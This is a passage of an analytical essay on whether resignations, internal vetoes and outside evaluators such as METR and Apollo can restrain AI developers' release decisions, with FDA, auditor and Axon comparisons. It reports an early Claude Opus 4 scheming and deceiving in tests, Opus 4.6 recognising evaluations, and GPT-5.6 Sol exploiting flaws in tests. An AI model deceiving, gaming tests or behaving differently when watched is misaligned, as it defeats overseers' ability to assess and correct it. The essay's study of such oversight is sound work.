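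This was a severe test of whether published dissent has consequences for those behind an override. The objectors were experts, and their written reasons were public. Yet Woodcock kept her job and became acting head of the agency in 2021. Sarepta's share price rose by about three-quarters on the day of the approval.

Woodcock had advantages that an AI company's leaders might lack. The reviewers could only advise, so she broke no rule by rejecting their advice. Patients' families had campaigned hard for the drug and would have blamed the agency for a refusal. She also had a serious argument, since the disease is fatal and patients had few alternatives. A chief executive who released a model against a formal veto would break the company's own rules, and the best argument for doing so might be a competitor's launch date.

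Anthem, a large health insurer, at first declined to cover eteplirsen because its benefit was unproven. That refusal can't be attributed entirely to the reviewers' objections, because even the drug's official label acknowledged that a clinical benefit had not been established. The refusal hurt Sarepta and its patients, while the official who had overruled the reviewers lost nothing. A published objection can deter an override only if the harm reaches the person who orders it. A chief executive with a large shareholding is more exposed to such harm than a civil servant.

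The dissent didn't determine the outcome of the next case either. In August 2019 the FDA refused to approve golodirsen, a similar drug from Sarepta, and Unger, who had stayed at the agency, signed the refusal. Sarepta appealed, and the agency approved the drug in December.

### Whether critics should stay

Resignation removes the people who care enough to object the next time. The eteplirsen case illustrates this problem, which Hirschman warned about in his work on easy exit. Ronald Farkas, one of the drug's leading critics among the reviewers, left the FDA shortly before the approval. Sarepta's shares rose on the news of his departure, which suggests that investors saw one fewer obstacle.

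Employees who stay can also do things that former employees could not. Murati, by her account, was able to keep a model from skipping the safety board because she was still chief technology officer. A former executive would have had no reason to hear of the claimed exemption and no authority to correct it. Bengio concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public.

Departures also hurt a company where few people know the release process. Robinson had worked on 12 launch reports, and a successor may need several launches to learn which test results tend to look better than they are. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack on Hugging Face, and also notes significant turnover among the company's safety staff. His announcement doesn't explain the attack, since the problems with the agents had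 begun in May, but it meant the company was about to replace a senior safety manager just as it faced its most serious incident.

The case for staying weakens if leadership rarely listens. Suppose a critic expects ten more disputes before leaving anyway, and has a one-in-twenty chance of winning each. The chance of winning at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If the chance in each dispute is one in two hundred, the total falls to about 5 per cent, and a public resignation with a 10 per cent chance of changing something comparable would be the better choice. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the critic's recent record matters more than the seniority of the post. A critic who has won two arguments this year has a better reason to stay than one who has lost thirty.

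The critic should also consider who would replace them. Resigning weakens internal opposition only a little if the successor would raise most of the same objections, but a lot if leadership would choose someone more agreeable. The second outcome is an especially serious problem for an internal officer with a veto wherever leadership appoints the successor, as it may be able to at Anthropic.

Some people leave because staying damages their judgement. A researcher who has accepted ten releases with misgivings may find the eleventh easier to accept. Bengio writes that for years he believed what he needed to believe to continue work he loved. An officer who has stopped objecting makes a release look more respectable without making it safer, so losing that officer, whatever their title, does not weaken the check.

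The objection therefore holds for a critic who still has influence and whose successor would have less. It is weaker for a critic whom leadership ignores, and weaker still if that critic has information outsiders can use. Kokotajlo could do more about the Indian test by talking to journalists in 2024 than by staying at a company that had already kept it quiet for more than a year.

### When an open override is expensive

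One resignation rarely costs a company enough to change leadership's decision. In the worked example, a two-week delay would cost about $259 million in sales. If each departing researcher cost the company $5 million in recruitment and lost work, leadership would need to expect 52 departures before waiting became cheaper. Losing one of a few key people would cost far more than $5 million, and a resignation that led to a lawsuit or many more resignations would also cost more. Even so, the comparison explains why OpenAI's staff could force a reversal in 2023 and why no resignation since is known to have stopped a release.

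When researchers resign one at a time, the next override can become cheaper. Suppose 60 researchers would resign if leadership released a model against a veto. Losing them would cost $300 million, so leadership waits. But if 20 of them have already left over other grievances, losing the remaining 40 would cost only $200 million, and leadership releases the model. The earlier resignations also hurt the company, but that loss has already happened, so it doesn't affect the decision.

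Staff who want to support a veto would therefore do better to commit together in advance. They could each sign a pledge to resign if leadership released a model that the internal officer had refused. The pledge would take effect only once 60 people had signed, so nobody would have to go first, and leadership would know it could avoid the resignations by not releasing the model. Leadership might dismiss the signatories early, but dismissing 60 researchers would do about as much damage as their resignations.

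Such a pledge is much harder to organise than the 2023 letter. Microsoft's offer protected the signatories' pay, and getting Altman back protected the value of their shares. Staff who oppose a release would probably be acting against their own financial interest, particularly while OpenAI and Anthropic prepare to go public. More than 1,000 AI workers petitioned the US government for regulation in September, which suggests that many are worried. But signing a petition is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a job, and the signatories were asking a government for help rather than threatening their employers.

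The override also has to be clear enough for people to agree on what happened. Staff, journalists and a court can check a claim such as "The committee refused this model on 3 March and leadership released it on 10 March." Coxon's and Robinson's complaints about racing and culture may both be right, but leadership can answer them by promising to do better. When a refusal is in writing, releasing the model anyway is a definite event that staff can react to, so leadership has a reason to settle the dispute before the release.

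Finally, most staff have to think that the officer is right, or at least entitled to decide. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they lost because almost none of their employees accepted their use of it. An officer can build that acceptance in advance by explaining ordinary approvals and delays to employees as they happen. Employees who first hear an explanation from the officer during a crisis have no reason to trust them.

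## When outside evaluators withhold endorsement, and whether the threat is credible

An outside evaluator has no vote on a release and no workforce whose departure would hurt the developer. All it can withhold is its endorsement. From weakest to strongest, an evaluator can:

1. stay silent, so that the public never learns what it thinks of the model
2. call its results inconclusive
3. decline to assess the model
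4. publish its disagreement with the developer's case for safety
5. advise against release

This order reflects how easily leadership can respond to each choice. Silence needs no response. If an evaluator calls its results inconclusive, leadership can blame the test, and if it declines to assess the model, leadership can still truthfully say that the evaluator reported no serious problem. If the evaluator publishes a disagreement, leadership has to defend its own argument. If it advises against release, leadership must either comply or openly override the advice. The order can differ in individual cases. A refusal to assess a model, from an evaluator that had spent a month inside the company, would probably do more damage to the company than a published complaint about the size of a survey.

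### Silence

The launch of GPT-6 Astra shows how little an outsider can learn from an evaluator's absence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model on 3 September, describes robustness tests that the company ran with Gray Swan, which develops automated attacks on AI systems. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* also names the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research as outside testers. METR's dated list of its own evaluations goes from GPT-5.6 Sol in June to Claude Opus 5.5 in late September, with no entry for Astra.

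This gap does not show a refusal. The list has no entry for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4 either, so METR often publishes no evaluation of a major model. OpenAI may not have invited METR, or METR may have had no staff to spare. The two organisations were still working together. METR's *Updates* for October include a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

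Outsiders could infer more from an evaluator's silence if evaluators usually published their findings. Suppose that one release in ten has a serious problem, and that an evaluator stays silent about all of those and half of the rest. Its silence then raises the chance of a serious problem only from 10 to about 18 per cent. If it stayed silent about just one in twenty of the rest, its silence would raise the chance to about 69 per cent. These figures are invented, but METR's record looks much more like the first case. Confidentiality also keeps outsiders from learning why an evaluator is silent. Under the rules in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), even METR staff know an unreleased model only by an animal codename unless they work on its evaluation.

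### Inconclusive results

METR's main measure of a model is its time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. In June 2026 METR could not measure this reliably for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model often exploited flaws in the tests instead of solving the tasks. METR (2026) estimated 11.3 hours if it counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It considered none of these "a robust measurement". The 71-hour estimate had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

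However, METR did give a judgement on the question that mattered most for the launch. It did not believe that Sol met the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, or that the model could fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. Leadership could therefore accept the failed measurement without losing METR's support on the threshold. R&D World reports that OpenAI launched the model to selected partners on the day METR published. For the wider launch, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) concluded that Sol did not reach even the High threshold for self-improvement, the tier below Critical.

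An inconclusive result is more serious when it concerns the safeguards on the product that customers will use. In the case described in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said that it had dealt with a problem and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed the final version blocked every verified high-severity attempt to get harmful cyber help. But the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test that version before release, and Transformer objected that the public had only OpenAI's word to rely on. OpenAI's leadership had no negative finding from the institute to answer, but a tester with the expertise to find a failure had not been able to look properly.

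### Declining to assess

In February 2026 Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had given it early versions of the model in late January, less than two weeks before the release. According to the model's system card, Apollo found no flagrant misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model remarked so often on seeming to be in a test that its good behaviour proved little. Apollo thought that useful evidence would require substantial further experiments, which would take too long. In the card, Anthropic tells readers not to count Apollo's work as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

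Anthropic published this explanation and released the model. It deserves some credit for being open, since it could have listed Apollo among its testers and let readers assume it had endorsed the model. But Apollo's decision to decline had no effect on the release date that outsiders can detect. A leadership that expected bad news might even prefer this outcome, because "not enough time" is much easier to publish than "unsafe". There is no evidence that Anthropic gave Apollo little time for that reason. Still, the developer decides how long testers get, and Anthropic isn't the only one to keep testing short. MindStudio, a software company, reports that Apollo had roughly three days with GPT-6 Astra.

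An evaluator can also reject an endorsement that others have read into its work. METR tested GPT-4 and an early Claude model in 2023, and people began to call the work an audit. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the organisation objected that "we should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude" and described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations. METR had lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation and had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies, and there was no formal expectation that the results would affect deployment. Such a correction can't affect the original launch, but it makes using the evaluator's name so loosely again harder for leadership.

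### Published disagreement

METR's clearest disagreements with a developer concern Anthropic's Risk Reports. In May 2026 METR reviewed the February report's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. It wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR thought was weak evidence about risk because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully. METR still agreed with the conclusion because its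 own tests and the months since the release had provided better evidence.

Anthropic responded by preparing a revision, and METR reviewed the planned changes. METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* contains the same verdict despite the changes. METR said it expected the public report to match those changes in content and promised a further review if the final text differed enough to affect its opinion. METR (2026) had followed a similar process in March, reviewing an 11 February version and a 3 March version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. This arrangement gives an evaluator some influence over what a developer tells the public, but no comparable influence over the release, which had already happened both times.

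The next dispute was about Anthropic's August report, which raised the company's assessment of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from very low to low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. After Anthropic commented on their draft, they made minor changes to wording and clarity but changed no conclusions.

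A third review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. This comes closer to disagreement about the facts. A developer that doesn't acknowledge an early warning in time may be late with the next set of safeguards.

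In all three reviews, METR criticised Anthropic's argument but accepted its conclusion. An honest evaluator sometimes has to do this, but leadership can then quote only the agreement. A spokesperson asked whether METR objected can truthfully answer that METR agrees the risk is low. It therefore matters whether an evaluator has rejected the conclusion or only the reasoning for it. Rejecting the conclusion directly challenges the release, and METR's published reviews of Anthropic in 2026 contain no clear example of this.

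The October agreement also creates a difficulty for leadership. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do much harm, that argument weakens with each more capable successor. METR has in effect said publicly that Anthropic will need a better argument later. An evaluator that later refused to endorse a model could point to this warning, and leadership could hardly call the refusal a surprise.

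### Advice against release

The strongest verdict on record is from May 2025. Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that, in situations where deception was useful, it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised "against deploying this model either internally or externally". This advice went further than most vetoes because it covered staff use as well as the public launch.

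Anthropic did not release that version. In the system card for Opus 4, it explained that the early version had been much too willing to follow harmful instructions, that its own staff had seen the same problem, and that the company had since largely fixed it. Anthropic released a later version and published Apollo's advice on the same day.

Anthropic did not release the version of the model that Apollo had warned about, but that does not show that the warning influenced the decision. Developers test many unfinished versions of a model and expect to improve them, so leadership may never have wanted to release this one and may have given up almost nothing by following the advice. Apollo may have helped by showing how serious the problem was, or Anthropic may have fixed it because of its own tests. The same advice about a finished model with a launch date would be a harder test of an evaluator's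 influence, but no such case is publicly known.

Apollo's published advice concerned a version of the model that customers never used, so they could not tell from it whether Apollo would have endorsed the version they got. Leadership can answer almost any objection by changing the model and declaring the objection out of date. That reply is fair if the change works, but the evaluator is the obvious party to confirm that it does, and leadership may not want to allow time for a second test.

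### When the public hears the verdict

| Verdict | Became public | Timing relative to release |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo advises against an early Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Same day as the release of a later version |
| Apollo declines to assess Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Same day as the release |
| METR finds Anthropic's report on automated research inadequate | 8 May 2026 | About three months after the release of Opus 4.6 |
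| METR can't measure GPT-5.6 Sol reliably | 26 June 2026 | Same day as the launch to partners, 13 days before the wider launch |
| METR finds Anthropic's report on misalignment inadequate | 20 October 2026 | 14 weeks after the date up to which the report covered Anthropic's models |

None of these verdicts reached the public before the model's first release outside the company. Only the verdict on Sol came before the wider launch, and it was favourable on the main question. Both of Apollo's verdicts appeared in Anthropic's system cards, so Anthropic chose when the public learned of them.

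Before a launch, an evaluator can influence the decision only in private, by persuading leadership while there is still time to act or by making it worry about what will follow publication. A verdict published after the launch can still affect the next model, and METR's reviews look designed mainly for that. Its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in 2026, assessed whole companies instead of single models, and METR intends to repeat the assessment periodically, regardless of release schedules. This is sensible if much of the danger comes from models that a company's own staff use, but it means a review may not coincide with any launch that it could delay.

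### Whether an evaluator would leave

Income is the easiest to assess of the things METR could lose by speaking out. METR could still pay its staff if every developer stopped working with it, because it takes no money from AI companies. In August it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, and it also has a small contract with the European AI Office.

METR could still do some work if developers cut off its access, as it has evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models without the companies' involvement. But an evaluator working this way can't examine unreleased models, internal incidents or the developer's own test results. Losing access would therefore make METR's opinion much less valuable, even though the organisation would survive.

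METR has been unusually frank about how this dependence affects its work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which of their secrets it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. As a courtesy, METR sent them a draft a week before publication, and it made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

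The companies had two other protections. Any of them could leave without the public being told, until it approved the use of its information. The published report names four participants, and a reader cannot tell whether a fifth took part and left. The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned these changes only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Some details that supported METR's main claims were left out without a note.

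METR said that its need for good working relationships had influenced both the option of a silent exit and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The omitted claims matter least, because a careful author might have cut them anyway. Avoiding comparisons is a bigger concession, because a customer choosing between two developers, or an investor deciding which to fund, wants to know which one is more careful.

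METR stands by its conclusions and says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Even so, an evaluator that softens its comparisons to stay on good terms is unlikely to break off relations over a moderately bad release. Leadership can infer this from the same disclosure.

However, evaluators have criticised developers and kept their access. Anthropic gave Apollo early versions of Opus 4.6 eight months after Apollo had advised against deploying an early version of Opus 4. METR published its verdict on Anthropic's February report in May, and in October the company gave METR far deeper access than before. OpenAI included both evaluators in its November pilot. Speaking out may therefore be less risky than evaluators fear, at least at these two companies. But there is no recorded case of a verdict stopping an important launch, and company leaders might not tolerate one that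 did.

An evaluator that works with several developers has less to lose by leaving one of them, but it may lose more than that developer's share of its access. Suppose four developers each provide a quarter of the access an evaluator values. If it leaves one, it loses 25 per cent. If each of the other three then has a one-in-five chance of dropping it as a difficult partner, the expected loss rises to 40 per cent. The actual risk would depend on why the evaluator left, since a departure over a clear breach of agreed terms should worry the others less than one over a difference of judgement.

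### Terms that make leaving less necessary

How much an evaluator can say while keeping its access depends on its contract, and METR's contracts in 2026 varied widely.

| METR's work | Could the developer block METR's conclusions? | What would the public learn about redactions? |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Risk Report*, February to March | No, but the company could first leave silently | Only those METR judged highly relevant |
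| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Yes, if they depended on non-public information | METR disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its post |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment argument, October | Yes, Anthropic could veto the whole review | METR stated that there were none |
| Assessments of automated research at Anthropic, November | No | METR could disclose them and say whether its findings depended on them |

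For Sol, METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the company would check only for confidential material. METR changed none of its conclusions, but still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The same informal approach seems to have worked for GPT-5 in 2025. Lucas Sato, a member of METR's technical staff, later listed what the published report left out: details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said none of it had affected the conclusions or tone. But such an understanding is weakest when an evaluator advises against a major launch, which is when the evaluator most needs it. A company that had tolerated mild criticism might then insist on its legal rights.

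The terms improved on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees and that METR would publish its results. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six evaluators have this access and that the company can't veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. The review of 20 October still came under the older terms because METR had agreed to it before the announcement.

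Anthropic soon used its right to redact. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR's current principles for working with companies allow it to disclose that a developer has redacted something and whether its findings depend significantly on the missing material.

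This warns the public when the evidence can't be released. It protects METR's verdict from censorship, but outsiders have to take the verdict largely on trust. A developer that disputed a harsh conclusion could say that METR had misread evidence that outsiders aren't allowed to see. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so such a dispute would be hard to settle from outside.

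Better terms also change which threats are credible. An evaluator that can publish a harsh verdict and keep working with the developer has little reason to leave over a bad release, since leaving would attract some extra attention but end its chance to examine the next model. It has a much better reason to leave if the developer suppresses its conclusions or denies it the evidence it needs, because its access is then worth less while its involvement still makes the company look respectable. Leadership should therefore take a threat to publish more seriously than a threat to leave when the dispute is about the model, and the reverse when it is about the evaluator's freedom to work.

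Gyges (2026) doubts that any such arrangement can restrain a developer. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* argues that METR has too few staff, isn't meaningfully independent, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. Gyges was responding to an essay in which Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A bank can't remove its supervisors the way Anthropic can remove its evaluators. Gyges also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. He thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to recuse itself.

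His article appeared a month before the October terms, which removed the veto over METR's conclusions. Those terms don't resolve his main objection, because Anthropic could still end the arrangement. Social ties are a subtler problem than money because they affect how a criticism feels to the person writing it. An evaluator might sincerely decide that a claim isn't solid enough to publish, without realizing that it would have published the same claim about strangers. But METR's reviews of Anthropic are harsh enough to show that such ties haven't silenced it.

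Revoking the arrangement would also be more awkward for Anthropic than it would have been a year ago. Amodei has publicly committed the company to continued access for embedded evaluators, and Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. If METR left in public protest, Anthropic's leadership would have to explain how it was keeping these promises, though it could do so fairly easily by naming another evaluator.

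### Dropping an evaluator or choosing a gentler one

A developer can usually reduce an evaluator's influence without dismissing it. It can stop inviting the evaluator, and if the evaluator has worked on only some models in the past, outsiders won't notice. It can keep inviting the evaluator but give it three days, an early version of the model or a narrow question. Or it can add a second evaluator whose methods are less likely to find a problem, and quote that one first.

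A developer can do just as well by managing what the evaluator sees. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was an early example of a kind of review METR now does regularly. METR had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith, and it acknowledged that its practices would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review. Employee-like access should make gaming harder, because an evaluator inside the company can compare what managers say with what it learns from staff and internal tools.

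A developer can choose a favourable verdict much more easily if it can end an evaluator's work without disclosing it. Suppose a model has a serious flaw and three evaluators, working independently, each have a 70 per cent chance of finding it. A developer that uses one evaluator and must publish the result gets a clean verdict 30 per cent of the time. If it can use all three and quietly end its work with any that find the flaw, it has at least one clean verdict to publish about 66 per cent of the time. If it must publish all three results, all three miss the flaw less than 3 per cent of the time. Adding evaluators therefore strengthens the check only if the developer can't hide unfavourable verdicts.

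Leadership can get a favourable evaluation without finding a dishonest evaluator, because honest evaluators can differ in what they test, how much evidence they demand and whether they give an overall verdict. A security firm might report that a model resists every attack in its collection, while an organisation that studies deception declines to assess the same model. Both could be right, and leadership could put the security firm's result at the top of its announcement.

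Financial auditing offers better evidence on this practice, because public companies have been hiring and replacing auditors for much longer. In *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (2000), Clive Lennox estimated that British companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite choice about whether to change auditors, so shopping for an opinion did work. Earlier research had suggested otherwise, because companies that changed auditors did not obtain better opinions afterwards. By Lennox's logic, an AI developer that changed evaluators and still received some criticism might have avoided something worse.

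Anthropic's choice of evaluators shows how hard it is to judge motive. Besides METR, the company works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and it is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Variety makes sense, since METR is not the obvious organisation to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But Accenture earns money by helping its clients adopt Anthropic's models. This gives it a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic that METR lacks, even if the income is a tiny part of its revenue and its work is excellent. Operational independence is difficult too, because METR's embedded team works in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment.

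An observer can look for signs of evaluator shopping by comparing which evaluators successive system cards name, how many days each had, which version it tested and whether it gave an overall verdict. If the evaluator changes after a harsh verdict, it is worth asking both sides why. If the developer answers but the former evaluator says it can't comment, the contract may be keeping the evaluator quiet, so its silence doesn't necessarily mean it has nothing to say.

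## Who makes it costly to ignore an outside evaluator

Evaluators such as METR and Apollo can't fine a developer, cancel its contracts or sell its shares, so they depend on other people to do these things. In the earlier formula, s × a × H, those people determine both a, the chance of a reaction, and H, the harm the reaction does to leadership.

### What each audience could do, and what it has done

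The last column of this table covers 2025 and 2026. It counts only responses that have a public link to an evaluator's verdict.

| Audience | What it could do | How it would learn of a refusal | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators and state attorneys general | Demand documents, seek penalties, go to court | Publication, or a direct report if the evaluator's contract allows one | None publicly known |
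| Large customers | Put off adopting the model, or switch to a competitor | System cards, the press, their own security staff | None publicly known |
| Investors | Sell shares, pay less for new ones, vote against directors | The press, or the developer's own disclosures | None publicly known |
| Insurers | Raise premiums, exclude AI losses, insist on an evaluation | Questions they ask before selling a policy | None publicly known |
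| Staff | Object, resign, or threaten to resign together | Colleagues who worked with the evaluator, often before the public hears | No resignation publicly attributed to a verdict |
| Press | Report the verdict and question leadership | The evaluator, a system card or a leak | Coverage and criticism, but no known delay to a release |

These audiences may care more than the table suggests. They have had little to react to, because no evaluator is known to have publicly advised against a finished frontier model before its launch. Some reactions would also be invisible, since a bank that read a METR review and put off moving to a new model would have no reason to announce it.

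Anthropic's sales give a rough indication of whether customers react to an outside evaluator's criticism. The company's revenue grew by about 144 per cent in the quarter when METR published its critical review of the report on automated research. Customers clearly did not leave in large numbers, though revenue might have grown even faster without the review, which did not concern a fault that customers would notice.

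Regulators have the strongest powers, but they need legal grounds to use them. An evaluator's findings could help California prove that OpenAI had broken its Frontier Governance Framework, but a refusal to endorse a model doesn't prove a breach by itself. An evaluator would therefore help a regulator most by naming the commitment it thinks the developer has broken.

Insurers would pay part of the cost of an accident, so they have good reason to read evaluations. But a policy limits their losses. An insurer that would pay at most $100 million has little reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion, even though evaluators such as METR worry most about the largest disasters.

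Journalists can't do much themselves to penalize a developer for ignoring an outside evaluator, but most of the other audiences rely on them. A purchasing manager is more likely to read an article such as Transformer's on GPT-5.5 than a long system card, though there is no evidence that any customer acted on that article.

### Auditors who resign

Investors can at least see when a company's auditor leaves. A US listed company must disclose a change of auditor within four business days and state whether the auditor resigned or the company dismissed it. It must also disclose "reportable events", such as a warning from the auditor that it can no longer rely on management's statements.

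Research on share prices in the few days around an auditor's announcement that it is resigning has produced mixed results. *How do investors react to auditor resignations?* (2019) used a longer period and found that prices start to fall 60 days before the announcement and keep falling for at least 30 days afterwards. Some investors had presumably heard of or guessed at the trouble beforehand.

A share price fall spread over three months is hard to attribute to the auditor's resignation. Lee, in *Auditor Changes and Stock Price Crashes*, found that the Big Four accounting firms tend to resign from clients whose share prices are at high risk of crashing. Some of those prices would have fallen even if the auditor had stayed. The research is therefore good evidence that resignations accompany bad news, but much weaker evidence that a resignation itself costs a company any particular amount.

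The stated reasons for an auditor's resignation also matter. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened US rules on auditing and disclosure, share prices reacted negatively to reportable events. According to *How do investors react to auditor resignations?*, this suggests that investors had begun to use the specific reasons instead of treating every resignation as bad news.

However, companies seldom volunteer useful reasons for firing an auditor. They may reveal much more when a regulator asks, as Mendoza College of Business' *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows* describes. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission asked Blue Wave Group why it had fired its auditor. The company replied that the auditor had misled it about the auditor's own expertise and had assigned it a student as the main contact.

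Investors can also learn from when a company changes auditors. *Determinants and consequences of auditor switching during fiscal year‐end audit fieldwork* (2023) examined companies that switched while the year-end audit was under way. Compared with companies that switched at other times, they were more likely to announce corrections to their accounts in the new auditor's first year, but made fewer adverse disclosures about the change. Their share prices still did worse, relative to the market, than those of the other companies.

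If an evaluator left two weeks before a model's launch, an investor could draw a similar conclusion, but only if somebody disclosed the departure. A listed company also has to find another auditor, whereas an AI developer can usually launch without another evaluator. And investors care about false accounts because they cost them money, but they might care much less about a danger that would mostly hurt other people.

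Even a weak reaction from investors could matter if a developer's shares trade publicly. Suppose, for illustration, that the company is worth $500 billion. A 0.1 per cent fall in its share price would erase $500 million of value, compared with the $259 million in sales lost to a two-week delay in the worked example. But large companies' shares often move by 1 per cent in a day for no clear reason, so leadership might never know that the refusal had cost anything. Investors might also dislike a delay, in which case leadership would expect the share price to fall whether the company delayed the release or went ahead without the endorsement.

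### Axon and the Taser drone

Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, had an AI Ethics Board of 12 outside academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. The board could only advise, but the company had often listened, keeping facial recognition off its body cameras and withdrawing a tool for collecting data from social media.

In May 2022 Axon's ethics board voted eight to four against even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, which police would have used only where they might otherwise have fired a gun. On 2 June, less than ten days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a far more ambitious plan to station such drones in schools and other public places, a use the board had never considered. The board's chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*,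 2023) that he had "begged" Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board, as its operating principles required.

Nine members resigned on 6 June, writing in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". Smith had told the Associated Press days before that he was pressing ahead, but Axon now halted the project, as MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) recounts. The resignations were not the only cause, because the plan had also alarmed people outside the company. Still, few public resignations have come so close to producing an immediate reversal.

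The campaign group Open MIC says that Axon restarted the Taser drone project within months of pausing it. In September 2022 the company introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, led by one of its own executive vice presidents, to advise on "a limited number of products per year". In July 2023 it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. A spokesperson told The Markup that September that Axon was still exploring the Taser drone but had none for sale. By then the old board's recommendations and reports seemed to have disappeared from the company's website.

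Axon's shareholders rejected a proposal to discontinue the drone. A foundation that promotes nonviolence made the proposal, citing the former board members' concerns, and it received 13.67 per cent of votes, according to PRI, an investor network. Customers did not leave the company either. Revenue rose from $1.19 billion in 2022 to $2.78 billion in 2025, according to Axon's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

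Taser drones for responding to mass shootings were still among Axon's research concepts in May 2026, according to Quartr's *TD Cowen's 54th Annual Technology, Media & Telecom Conference summary* (2026). Axon's drone business has meanwhile grown much larger. In November the company agreed to a $1.2 billion deal to become the exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in the United States and Canada (Roebuck, 2026, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*).

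There is no public sign that Axon has sold a Taser drone in the four and a half years since the resignations. That could be a lasting effect of the protest, but armed drones that fly indoors are also hard to build, and schools may not have wanted them. Someone inside Axon would have to say which reason mattered most.

The board members who resigned gave up their influence over Axon's other decisions. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that can recognise about 7,000 people on a watch list, according to the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. Six years earlier, Axon had held back from facial recognition on ethical grounds after the board advised against it. Axon might have run the test even if the members had stayed, but they would have had a chance to object first.

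Axon could pause with little financial loss because it had announced a concept and had no product to ship. An AI developer with a finished model loses sales every day it waits. The danger of Axon's drone was also easier to picture. Any parent can imagine an armed drone in a classroom, but a finding that a model might evade its developer's oversight has to be explained.

Other companies were also free to pursue the idea that Axon had paused. CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* reported that another company's drones, armed with pepper spray, were due to enter schools in three states in the 2026 school year. *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) describes a Florida high school where, by October, remote pilots could send drones with sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel after an attacker. The nine members had objected to armed,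 AI-assisted policing in schools in general, not just to Tasers, but their resignations could restrain only the company they had advised.

### Aducanumab and the buyer that said no

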